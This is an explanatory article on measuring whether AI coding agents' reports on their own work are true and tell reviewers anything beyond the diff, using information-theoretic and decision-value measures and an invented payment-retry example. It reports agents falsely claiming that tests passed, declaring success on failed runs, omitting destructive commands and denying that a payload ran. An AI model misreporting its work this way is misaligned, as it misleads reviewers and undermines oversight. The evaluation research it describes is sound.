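# How to measure whether an AI agent's report on its own work tells a reviewer anything new

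## What an agent's report can add to the work it describes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Most research on how agents report on their work concerns software. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term agentic coding for work in which autonomous agents generate, modify and submit code. A developer describes a goal, does something else, and comes back to a finished change and the agent's description of what it did.

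A reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model, then decides whether to accept the change. The reviewer inspects the artifact, which is the finished work, such as a code change, a file, or the final state of a web page. In software, the artifact is usually a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. On GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, an agent submits its diff as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project. The pull request has a description at the top.

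The reviewer already has the diff, so the agent's report helps only if it is true and contains something the diff does not. Descriptions written by people often add nothing to the diff. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) collected 22 sets of guidelines and identified eight recommended elements: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, an explanation of the tests, links to related issues, the kind of feedback the author wants, an order for reading the files, and screenshots. They then looked for these elements in about 80,000 pull requests. The most common, at 55%, was an explanation of the code, which is also the element a reviewer could most easily do without, because they can read the code itself. Only 13.66% of the pull requests that contained tests explained them. The count excludes reasons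 for the change because the language model that labelled the descriptions was right only 30% of the time when it marked a reason as present.

### Self-reports and machine logs

A self-report is any text in which an agent describes its own work. The kind reviewers see most often is the change summary. Watanabe and colleagues reproduce an example in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restructured some code and then automatically wrote the pull request's description.

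Agents also keep action logs. For long projects, Anthropic recommends that the agent keep "lab notes" in a progress file, conventionally named CHANGELOG.md, that records the current status, completed tasks, and which approaches failed and why. The file is mainly for the agent to read in a later session, when the earlier conversation is gone, but a reviewer can read it too.

The agent also writes a closing report, the last message before it hands control back to the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that every turn ends with such a message, even though the main output of a run is often the code on the user's machine.

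Engineers also use the word "log" for a record the agent does not write. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys records produced by instrumentation, the wrappers and tracing hooks in the surrounding software that capture model calls and tool calls as they happen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) similarly distinguishes the agent's plan and report, which it classes as narration, from the log kept by the scaffold, the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls.

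The difference between a progress file and a machine log matters when a reviewer relies on an entry. "Ran the test suite, all green" in a progress file is a claim, and it may be false. A machine log records the command and its output. Machine logs can also be incomplete. If a log keeps the time and status of each call but not the output, a reviewer can't use it to establish what the tests showed. Wang and colleagues caution that even a detailed log may not provide sufficient evidence.

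### The trajectory, and how much of it a reviewer sees

The full record of a run is its trajectory. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, break it into a request, a series of rounds and a closing message. In a slightly condensed notation:

$$\tau = (u, r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_k, f), \qquad r_i = (m_i, c_i, o_i)$$

A run starts with the user's request $u$, continues for $k$ rounds, and ends with the agent's report $f$. Each round $r_i$ consists of a message $m_i$ from the agent, a tool call $c_i$ with its arguments, and the observation $o_i$ that the tool returned.

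The structure follows from how agents run. In Bolin's account, the software sends the request to the model, which produces either an answer or a tool call. If it produces a call, the software executes it, appends the output to the text so far, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another call. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

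Messages and observations deserve different amounts of trust, though the same file holds both. A message can contain a plan, an assumption or a claim of success, and the trajectory records it word for word whether or not it is true. An observation comes from the tool. Luo and colleagues suggest comparing the two, since a mismatch can expose an assumption that the agent never tested or a claim that goes further than the recorded checks. Even this record may be missing the model's full reasoning, which the Codex software passes along in encrypted form with a readable summary.

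A reviewer normally works from the request (or an issue that states it), the diff and the agent's summary, without the rest of the trajectory. For its Copilot agent, GitHub provides session logs that show the tools the agent used and some of its reasoning, but the reviewer opens them separately from the pull request. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a link to the log in each of the agent's commit messages, though the reviewer still has to open the log and read it.

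When Copilot pushes changes, GitHub does not by default run the project's automated workflows until a person approves them, because they can have access to secrets. If the project's tests are part of those workflows, the agent's report may be the only account of the test results until then.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about a run is missing from the agent's reports. For 37 coding tasks, a language model wrote questions about what had failed, what remained risky and what the agent had decided at four points in each run. A model then answered the same 4,799 questions from three sources. It scored 52.0% using the agent's accumulated reports, 73.6% using everything shown in the terminal, which was about four times as much text, and 92.7% using the full recorded context. Some of the gap could be detail that nobody needs, because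 a model chose the questions. But the gap between reports and full context was still 36 points on a sample of questions that two language models both labelled relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report a starker figure, with closing reports referring to about one action in eleven across 5,851 real sessions. Their method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the twelve test files" would count as one action out of twelve. Their totals work out to roughly four claims per report and 65 tool calls per session, so the share could hardly have been high. Most of those calls are probably file reads and searches that reviewers don't want to hear about. The figure is good evidence that reports are short, but measures like Xu and colleagues' are needed to tell whether they leave out anything important.

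### What a diff leaves out

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, uses the term "Decision Shadow" for everything around a change that the diff discards, including the reasons for it and the rejected alternatives. In the paper's sample commit, a program has to refresh a user's login when it expires, and the new code catches every error in the 400 range, which looks careless. According to the message, the login service returns inconsistent codes on expiry. A reviewer with only the diff might well ask for a narrower catch and so bring back the bug that the change fixed. The message also records why the author rejected two alternatives. Longer-lived logins would break security policy, and refreshing on a timer would create a race condition (a bug that depends on which of two operations finishes first). *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) makes a similar argument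 about large patches from outside contributors' agents, where the reviewer ends up reverse-engineering the purpose from the code.

Assumptions vanish too. Luo and colleagues describe an agent at work on cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries into typed objects and lets developers register "hooks", functions of their own that take over the conversion for a given type. The task was to add a mode that keeps the valid fields when others fail to convert. Midway, the agent wrote that it would build a separate path, and that this path would still preserve the behaviour of custom hooks. An AI reviewer with access to that message tested it. It registered a hook that always returns the value 999, and the old path duly returned 999. The new one returned 1. The faulty code was in the diff all along, but nothing there marked this spot as one where the agent had taken something for granted. (Whether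 such access helps reviewers in general is what Luo and colleagues' experiment tests.)

A report can also record which checks the agent ran and their results. A diff may contain a new test, but it doesn't show whether anyone ran the test or what the result was. In one of Xu and colleagues' archived runs, the agent's reports left out an earlier failure in pytest, a Python testing tool. A model reading the full record answered a question about the failure correctly all three times, while a model reading the reports never did.

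An agent can delete a database, deploy a build or overwrite somebody else's branch without changing a line of code, so the diff won't show it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count 1,148 tool calls, 0.3% of their total, that match patterns for irreversible commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletes. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs, in part to find runs in which the agent executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

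Work left undone is hard to see for a different reason. A diff lists only what changed, so it doesn't show a case the agent failed to handle. In Xu and colleagues' study, an agent working on Django, a web framework, identified a compatibility risk: with certain custom user models, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent did not describe this condition in its progress reports.

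These boundaries are not perfectly sharp. A code comment can include a reason, and a patient reviewer can rerun the tests or work out why a timer would have failed. With some effort, a reviewer can recover much of what a diff leaves out, so a report's value depends on what else the reviewer has and how much work they are willing to do.

### True, new, both or neither

A self-report can be faithful without containing new information, and vice versa. It is faithful if its claims about what the agent did are true. It contains new information if some of its content bears on the reviewer's decision and the reviewer cannot get that content from the material they would have anyway.

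Bolin's example of a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". If the agent did add the file, the message is true but redundant, because the diff already lists the file. Stetsenko's sample commit includes a line saying that longer-lived logins were rejected because of security policy. If that policy exists, the line is true and gives the reviewer information that the code doesn't contain.

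*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of a false report, in which the agent made an edit but was wrong about its effect. A user complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its routine discarded every chunk of SQL (database commands) because each chunk began with a comment.

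An empty report, such as Stetsenko's example of the commit message "refactor: clean up utils", gives the reviewer nothing to check. Other reports are only partly empty. In another of Xu and colleagues' Django runs, the agent had written two test scripts with different jobs, and its report mentioned a fake psql test (psql is a database command-line program) without identifying the scripts or explaining what each did. A reader learns that some test exists but can do very little with that information.

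Measurement is awkward because a false claim can look exactly like new information. "I ran the integration tests and they passed" concerns something the diff does not contain, so it seems to add a good deal whether or not the agent ran the tests. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. A score that counts new-looking content without checking it will reward invention. If the score checks only truth, an agent can get full marks by paraphrasing its own diff. The cattrs run also shows that even a false statement can be useful, when a sceptical reviewer can learn from it where to look.

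### The running example

The following case is invented, and small enough to take apart sentence by sentence. A shop's software has a payment client, the piece of code that sends charges to a payment gateway, the outside service that processes cards. Sometimes the gateway does not answer in time and the charge fails with a timeout. A developer asks an agent to make the client retry after timeouts. The agent changes the code and hands over the diff with this report:

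1. "Added retries to charge()."
2. "It retries three times with increasing delays."
3. "I chose three because the gateway blocks a fourth call within a minute."
4. "I could not run the integration tests because there were no credentials."
5. "All unit tests pass."
6. "This makes payments more reliable."

Unit tests check small pieces of code in isolation, and anyone with the repository can run them. The integration tests in this project call the gateway itself, so they need credentials.

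The trajectory shows that the agent opened the gateway's documentation and read the limit on calls there. It also shows that the credentials for the integration tests were indeed missing and that 2 of the 41 unit tests failed when the agent ran them.

Here, "three times" includes the first call. Otherwise, the code could make a fourth call, which the gateway blocks.

Claims as blatant as sentence 5 occur in practice. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026), a set of reviews of coding agents' trajectories, includes runs in which the agent claimed that all checks had passed when some had failed or the tools to run them were missing.

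## Defining "new": the comparison and the quantity to measure

Whether a sentence in a report is new depends on what the reviewer has already seen. Sentence 5 of the payment report, "All unit tests pass", is about something the diff doesn't show, so it is new to a reviewer who has only the diff. Suppose instead that the project has a server that runs the unit tests on every change and posts the results beside the code. The reviewer sees 39 passes and 2 failures before reading the report. They learn nothing new about the tests from sentence 5, although its conflict with the results may make them trust the other five sentences less.

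Projects differ on this point. At Google, according to *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026), integration tests typically start when an author sends a change to a reviewer, and failures appear in the review tool as comments that block the change until someone resolves them. On GitHub, the situation can change within an hour. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) explains that GitHub requests checks from a project's testing apps at every new commit, whether a developer or an agent wrote it. Workflows on a Copilot change, however, wait for a person's approval. Once the results are in, the reviewer can check sentence 5 against them. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of testing evidence in agents' pull requests, recommends this check.

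Whether a sentence is new also depends on what the reviewer already knows. A reviewer who has worked with the payment gateway for years may know its call limit, in which case sentence 3 only explains the agent's choice. If they also open the trajectory, they find the missing credentials there, and sentence 4 is no longer new either.

### What to fix before measuring

The baseline is everything the reviewer would have without the self-report. A score for new information compares the baseline with the baseline plus the report, so the score can change even when the reports don't. Something similar happened in *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models so that their behaviour and their stated rules agree. The training made behaviour easier to predict even without the stated rule, raising the accuracy of a predictor that had no access to it from 73.0% to 78.5%. This left less for the explanations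 to add, which lowered their measured benefit on normalized simulatability gain, a scale from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Switching on automatic tests halfway through a study of agents' reports would cause the same kind of drop.

The comparison also has to specify the reviewer and the decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, list what an experiment must specify before anyone can call a decision good or bad: an uncertain state of the world with known prior odds, a signal that people see, a set of actions, and a rule that scores each action in each state. They checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions against this standard. In 39, the researchers concluded that people's decisions fell short, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

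In code review, the state is whether the change is defective, which researchers might establish afterwards with hidden tests. The signal is the diff, with or without the report. The reviewer can accept the change or inspect it closely, and the scoring rule sets a penalty for each kind of mistake. The reviewer's identity and available time also matter, since a maintainer with an afternoon gets more out of a diff than a newcomer with ten minutes. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should score a decision against what the person could have known, so taking an umbrella because of a forecast isn't a mistake just because it stays dry.

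Suppose an agent has made 1,000 changes, of which 200 are defective. Accepting a defective change carries a loss of 5, inspecting a good one carries a loss of 1, and other outcomes carry no loss. Inspection always finds the defect. Using the diffs alone, the reviewer flags 100 defective changes and 80 good ones for inspection. Among the 820 unflagged changes, the reports on 60 of the 100 defective ones and 36 of the 720 good ones contain an admission, like sentence 4, that part of the code is untested. Assume that the reports add nothing on the flagged changes.

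| | Defective | Good | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged from the diff | 100 | 80 | 55.6% |
| Unflagged, report contains an admission | 60 | 36 | 62.5% |
| Unflagged, no admission | 40 | 684 | 5.5% |
| All changes | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |

If a change has probability $p$ of being defective, accepting it has an expected loss of $5p$ and inspecting it has an expected loss of $1-p$. Inspecting is therefore better when $p$ is above one sixth, about 16.7%. An unflagged change has a 12.2% chance of being defective (100 out of 820), so without the report the reviewer is right to accept it.

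### Conditional mutual information

The oldest way to put a number on "new" comes from information theory. Write $Y$ for the outcome (defective or good), $B$ for the baseline and $S$ for the self-report. The entropy $H(Y \mid B)$ is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the baseline is known. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an outcome with probability $p$ it equals

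$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Conditional mutual information is the further drop in uncertainty when the report joins the baseline:

$$I(Y;S \mid B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B,S).$$

For an unflagged change in the example, $p$ is 100/820 and the uncertainty is 0.535 bits. With the reports, the reviewer can split these changes into 96 with an admission, at 0.954 bits each, and 724 without one, at 0.308 bits each. The weighted average is 0.384 bits, so the reports supply about 0.15 bits per unflagged change. The reviewer becomes *less* certain about the 96, because they had been fairly sure those changes were good and now the odds are close to even. The reports still reduce uncertainty on average because the other 724 look safer.

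This quantity limits how much a report can improve accuracy. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. It proves that adding the chain of thought to the prompt raises the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the conditional mutual information in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of these). If $I$ is zero, the gain is zero, but otherwise the limit can be far above the actual gain. For the 820 unflagged changes, the limit is 46 percentage points. The actual gain is 3 points, from 720 correct decisions when the reviewer accepts every change to 744 when the reviewer follows the admissions.

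Mutual information also doesn't account for costs. If a missed defect cost 20 instead of 5, the reviewer would do best to inspect all 820 unflagged changes, with or without the reports. The reports would still carry 0.15 bits each, but they wouldn't change what the reviewer does.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a report is true. An agent that wrote "tests pass" whenever they failed and "tests fail" whenever they passed would provide as much mutual information as an honest agent, because an ideal reader who knew the pattern could invert every report.

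That ideal reader's unlimited computing power is a separate problem. Given the diff and the rest of the repository, the reader could trace every execution path and find most bugs without help. A report of a subtle bug would add almost nothing for them, though it might save a human reviewer a day.

### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the same difficulty. Intercepted messages in code have high mutual information with an enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. To anyone without that computation they are useless. Their remedy is to name the readers. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as linear models or a particular kind of neural network, each of which turns an input $x$ into probabilities $f[x]$ for the outcome. The uncertainty that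 remains for this family is the average surprise of its best member:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

Entropies of this kind give a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-information, which reduces to ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible function. If the family contains only readers who stop after two sentences, an admission in the fourth sentence has no usable information.

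With a limited family, processing a text can create usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and summarising a 3,000-line diff may too, even if every fact in the summary is already in the diff. Such a summary helps with reading, but a reviewer with more time could get the same facts from the code.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to information beyond a baseline. Their conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information uses the same subtraction as conditional mutual information, with $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ in place of $H$ in both terms. To estimate it, a researcher trains one predictor on the baseline and another on the baseline and the signal together, then subtracts the first score from the second. Training the second predictor on the signal alone gives wrong answers. For example, a report that contains only sentence 4 may well predict defects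 worse than the diff does, which would make the result negative even though the sentence covers something the diff lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder distortion when they looked for part-of-speech information in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Training the second predictor on the signal alone gave 0.20 bits for one layer and 0.16 for the next. Including the baseline in both predictors gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent difference between the layers.

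Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turned conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information into a score for rationales, the explanations that language models write for their answers. Their baseline is a vacuous rationale, a sentence that merely joins the question to the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained two copies of T5 Large, a mid-sized language model, to predict the answer. One copy, $g'$, sees only the vacuous rationale $b$, and the other, $g$, also sees the real rationale $r$. The score for an answer $y$ is

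$$\mathrm{REV} = \log g[r,b](y) - \log g'[b](y).$$

A positive score means the rationale supports the answer with something beyond the vacuous sentence. A score of zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it fails to support the answer.

Older metrics checked only whether a rationale helped a model predict the answer, and vacuous rationales scored highly on them. REV gives such rationales low scores by construction, so its results on real datasets are more persuasive. Human-written rationales scored 0.79 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, and 0.24 on CoS-E, an older set with known quality problems. On e-SNLI, where many explanations follow a template such as "A implies B", they scored 0.08. When crowdworkers judged 230 examples from ECQA, they ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as REV did.

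REV cannot measure whether a rationale is true, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They scored explanations that two large language models wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA got 59%, but their explanations' average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. LaMDA's explanations scored slightly higher because they supplied new support for whatever answer the model went on to give. An agent's "answer" is its claim that the work is finished, so applying REV to agents unchanged would reward a persuasive report on broken code. The predictors should instead predict an independently established outcome, such as the result of hidden tests.

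Length may inflate the score as well. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found a correlation of 0.895 between the $\mathcal{V}$-information of rationales and their average length across seven datasets. Seven datasets is a small sample, and longer rationales may instead score higher because they contain more information, but a study of agents' reports should still compare texts of similar length.

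*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value for a single case can be negative, even though the average can't. In the 1,000-change example, an admission on a defective change is worth about +2.4 bits because it moves the reviewer towards the truth, while the same admission on a good change is worth −1.2 bits. Ranking reports by their individual scores would therefore mark down the 36 admissions on good changes, even though all of them may be honest about untested code that happened to work.

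### The value of a report for a decision

The measures so far are in bits, and a reviewer cares about missed bugs and wasted hours. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define a quantity in the units of the decision itself. Let $R(X)$ be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees $X$, works out the correct probabilities and takes the best action $a$:

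$$R(X) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,Y) \mid X=x\big]\Big].$$

Here $u$ is the scoring rule. If $D$ stands for the decisions a reviewer makes without the report, the agent-complementary information value (ACIV) of the report is

$$\mathrm{ACIV}(S;D) = R(D \cup S) - R(D).$$

"Agent" in this name means any decision-maker, here the reviewer. The reviewer's decisions stand in for everything the reviewer knows. Guo and colleagues reason that if people use information, it will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. This helps because nobody can list everything a reviewer knows, but it also means that anything the reviewer saw but failed to use counts as missing.

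In the example, $D$ is the reviewer's flag. Without the reports, the reviewer misses 100 defects and inspects 80 good changes, for a loss of $100 \times 5 + 80 \times 1 = 580$. With the reports, an ideal reviewer also inspects the 96 changes with an admission, and so misses 40 defects and inspects 116 good changes, for a loss of $40 \times 5 + 116 \times 1 = 316$. The reports reduce the loss by 264 over 1,000 changes, or 0.264 per change. A reviewer with neither diff nor report would do best to inspect everything, for a loss of 800. Reading the diffs reduces that loss by 220, so on these invented numbers the reports reduce it by more than the diffs do.

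Nobody has such a table for real changes, so the value has to be estimated from data. This requires a set of past changes, each with its report, the decision a reviewer made without the report, and the true outcome. The researcher trains one model to predict the outcome from the decision alone and a second to predict it from the decision and the report. For each change, the researcher finds the action with the best expected payoff under each model's probabilities and scores both actions against the true outcome. The estimate is the average of the second model's score minus the first's. Guo and colleagues advise using cross-validation, in which a model is scored on cases outside its training data, and checking that the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

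The estimate is harder to make with text. If every report is unique, a flexible model can memorise which outcome went with each one and appear to predict perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) deal with this in *Explanations are a Means to an End* by sorting signals into a modest number of clusters and testing on held-out cases. The example sorts reports more crudely, by whether they contain an admission, and so ignores everything else in them, including sentence 3. Still, the method has worked on prose. In a test on chest X-rays, radiologists' written reports added value to the predictions of five image models, and vice versa.

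Conditional mutual information is a special case of decision value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the decision is to state a probability, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the value of a signal equals its mutual information with the outcome. A measurement in bits therefore measures value for one particular decision, which few reviewers face.

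The value of a report doesn't divide neatly among its sentences. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, give the extreme case of two random bits and an outcome that depends on whether they differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it. Something similar would happen with the payment report if the code made a first call and then three retries. The diff would show four calls, which looks harmless, and sentence 3 would mention a limit that the code seems to respect. Only a reviewer with both would see that the gateway blocks the last call.

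This quantity assumes an ideal decision-maker, which is its largest departure from practice. A real reviewer may skim past an admission or misjudge how much it matters. To test how well the measure predicts what people do, Guo and colleagues asked 421 participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI model. They disguised two features of each house so that participants could not easily use them. One model had access to both features and the other had neither, and added noise kept the two about equally accurate. The model with the extra features had an ACIV of 4.6 percentage points of error, against 2.0 for the other. Participants' errors fell by 6.2 points with the first and 6.0 with the second. The measure ranked the models correctly, but the difference between them was 0.2 points rather than the predicted 2.6, in an experiment designed to contain complementary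 information.

Both improvements were larger than the ACIV because the ACIV is measured from $R(D)$, the payoff from the *best* use of people's first guesses, and people don't always use their guesses that well. If everyone guesses 10% too high, for example, an ideal user of those guesses corrects for it, but the people themselves don't. So $R(D \cup S)$ is an upper limit on how well a reviewer can do with this information, but the ACIV is an upper limit on the improvement only if the reviewer already makes the best use of their own judgement. The reviewer in the 1,000-change example does, because the changes they flag are above the one-sixth threshold and the ones they accept are below it, so the most they can gain from the reports is 0.264.

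How much of this value the reviewer gets depends on how they use the reports. Amin and colleagues prove, for a class of loss functions that includes squared error, that the realised gain equals the ideal value minus a penalty for imperfect use, and that penalty can be larger than the value. Suppose that in the example the reviewer follows up every admission, but the confident tone of the other reports leads them to accept 60 of the 100 defective changes they would otherwise have flagged. That adds 300 to their loss, which is more than the 264 they saved. They would have done better without the reports, even though the reports contain as much information as before.

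### Reports that score zero

A report that restates the diff is a function of the diff. Write it as $S = f(B)$. A reader who knows $B$ can work out $f(B)$, so

$$p(Y \mid B, f(B)) = p(Y \mid B),$$

and neither the probabilities nor the best action changes. Conditional mutual information and decision value are both zero. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues prove a general version: an explanation computed entirely from material the reader already has cannot improve an ideal reader's decisions.

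Suppose that "This edits the payment client" appears in the reports on 82 of the unflagged changes. The reviewer already took the list of files into account when deciding what to flag, so the sentence doesn't separate good changes from defective ones. It appears on 10 defective changes and 72 good ones, so the share of defects among them is 12.2%, the same as before. The reviewer still accepts them all, and the cost stays at 580.

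Now suppose that every report reads "Done. All tests pass." The reviewer can't use it to divide the 820 changes into groups, so the probability of a defect is still 12.2% for each, and the cost is again 580. This holds even if the sentence is true of most of the changes. Some real agents come close to this pattern. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested coding agents on long chains of dependent tasks and found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based browser agents signalled completion in at least 99% of runs that researchers had made harder, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing when one of these agents reports that it has finished.

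With real reviewers, a report that only restates the diff may still score above zero, because ACIV compares the report with the reviewer's decisions, which may leave out much of the diff. If a reviewer overlooked a deleted safety check on line 2,140 and the report mentions it, the report has positive value, even though a careful reader could have found the deletion. A positive ACIV can therefore mean either that the report contains something from outside the diff or that the reviewer missed something in it. One way to separate these explanations is to add an outside summary, written from the baseline alone by a model that did not do the work, to both sides of the comparison. If the agent's report still has value when the reviewer already has a good outside summary, that value is less likely to come from helping the reviewer read the diff.

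Even a text with no information can shift people's decisions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps that highlighted the words most important to an AI model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10). If we compare reviewers who see a report with reviewers who see no text, we may mistake an effect like this for an effect of the report's content.

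The shift can also go the wrong way. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats an AI's advice as independent evidence when both drew on the same facts, a habit known as correlation neglect. They measure the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When the overlap is high, their model predicts that the person never does better with the advice than without it. A report that restates the diff is an extreme case, with an overlap of one. A reviewer who finds the code plausible and then takes a fluent paraphrase of it for a second opinion becomes more confident without learning anything, and may accept a change they would otherwise have inspected.

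## Checking whether the report is true

The measures so far can score a false report highly, so an evaluation also has to check whether the agent's claims are true. A person or a model splits the report into single claims, finds the evidence that could settle each one, labels each claim accordingly, and counts the labels.

### From sentences to a score

The first step is to split each sentence into separate claims, because a sentence can be half true. In sentence 4 of the payment report, the agent says that it did not run the integration tests and that there were no credentials, and either part could be false on its own. But a claim can lose its meaning when it stands alone. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gathered examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and discarded about 42% because a model judged the statement ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not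 considered overpopulation", which can't be checked without knowing what "This" refers to. *DeepFact* (2026), which covers long research reports, avoids the problem by checking whole sentences. If any part of a sentence is doubtful or false, the whole sentence gets that label.

The diff is enough to check a claim about the code, such as the three attempts in sentence 2, but checking a claim about the agent's actions requires the trajectory. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the claims in their sessions into actions (62.7%), outcomes (32.0%) and things the agent said it had not done (5.3%). An action claim holds if the log contains a matching tool call, and "I did not modify the config" holds if no entry touches that file. Outcome claims are harder to verify because they need a check and its result. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass" after a dozen steps in which it only ran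 text searches over the test files and never ran a test.

The evidence must also come from the same version of the work that the report describes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The healthy result on record came from an older version, and the new one had not started. *AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. Its evaluators found six unsupported reports on newly created agents. In four of them, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one of those four, GPT-5.6 Sol delivered a file that differed from every version it had run.

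Sometimes the evaluator needs a record from the environment as well as the trajectory. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studies runs in which a file with a hidden payload has the same name as a software module, so programs load the file instead of the module. Of the 13 final reports that mentioned the problem, 3 denied that the payload had run, but independent logs showed 2, 6 and 19 executions in those runs. The final state of the workspace was not enough to tell whether the payload had run, because the agent could have removed the traces afterwards.

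The evaluator uses the evidence to label each claim as supported, contradicted or uncheckable. *FeatureArc* (2026) applies a similar scheme to the common excuse that a failing test is unrelated to the agent's change. The excuse is supported if a test of the earlier code confirms it, contradicted if the trajectory shows otherwise, and unverified if the agent never checked. Yang and colleagues use only two labels for claims they can settle. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent asserted more than its records establish, even if it might be true, so their figure of 37.24% covers unproven claims as well as proven falsehoods.

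If $S$ claims are supported and $C$ are contradicted, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{S+C}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{decision-relevant facts correctly reported}}{\text{all decision-relevant facts}}.$$

The payment report contains nine claims. The last column of the table shows what happens when the evaluator has only the diff.

| Sentence | Claim | Evidence | Label | Label from the diff alone |
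|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent added retries to charge() | Diff | Supported | Supported |
| 2 | The client makes three attempts | Diff | Supported | Supported |
| 2 | The delays increase | Diff | Supported | Supported |
| 3 | The gateway blocks a fourth call within a minute | Documentation opened during the run | Supported | Unsupported |
| 3 | The agent chose three for that reason | None that settles it | Uncheckable | Unsupported |
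| 4 | The agent did not run the integration tests | Commands in the trajectory | Supported | Unsupported |
| 4 | There were no credentials | Environment | Supported | Unsupported |
| 5 | All unit tests pass | Test output: 2 of 41 failed | Contradicted | Unsupported |
| 6 | Payments are more reliable | None before release | Uncheckable | Unsupported |

The trajectory shows that the agent read about the limit, but not that it chose three because of the limit. Precision is 6 out of 7, or 86%. It would be 3 out of 4, or 75%, under *DeepFact*'s rule for whole sentences, so scores from two studies can be compared only if both split reports in the same way.

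Precision also weights all claims equally. The false statement about the tests lowers the score no more than a false statement about the delays would, and an agent could raise its score by adding trivial true claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, found a related problem with the models that check claims. All six models they tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones, and this difference was not visible in the overall score. An evaluation of agents should give a separate score for the claims on which acceptance depends.

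To calculate coverage, suppose a reviewer needs four facts: the number of attempts, the gateway's limit, the missing integration tests and the two failing unit tests. The agent reports the first three correctly, so coverage is 75%. The fourth doesn't count because what sentence 5 says about the unit tests is false.

### How summarization metrics work

Most automatic checks derive from research on summarization, where a model condenses a document that is its only source. That research distinguishes two kinds of hallucination, or false or invented content in a model's output. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds information that the source doesn't contain. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) traces the distinction to work from 2020.

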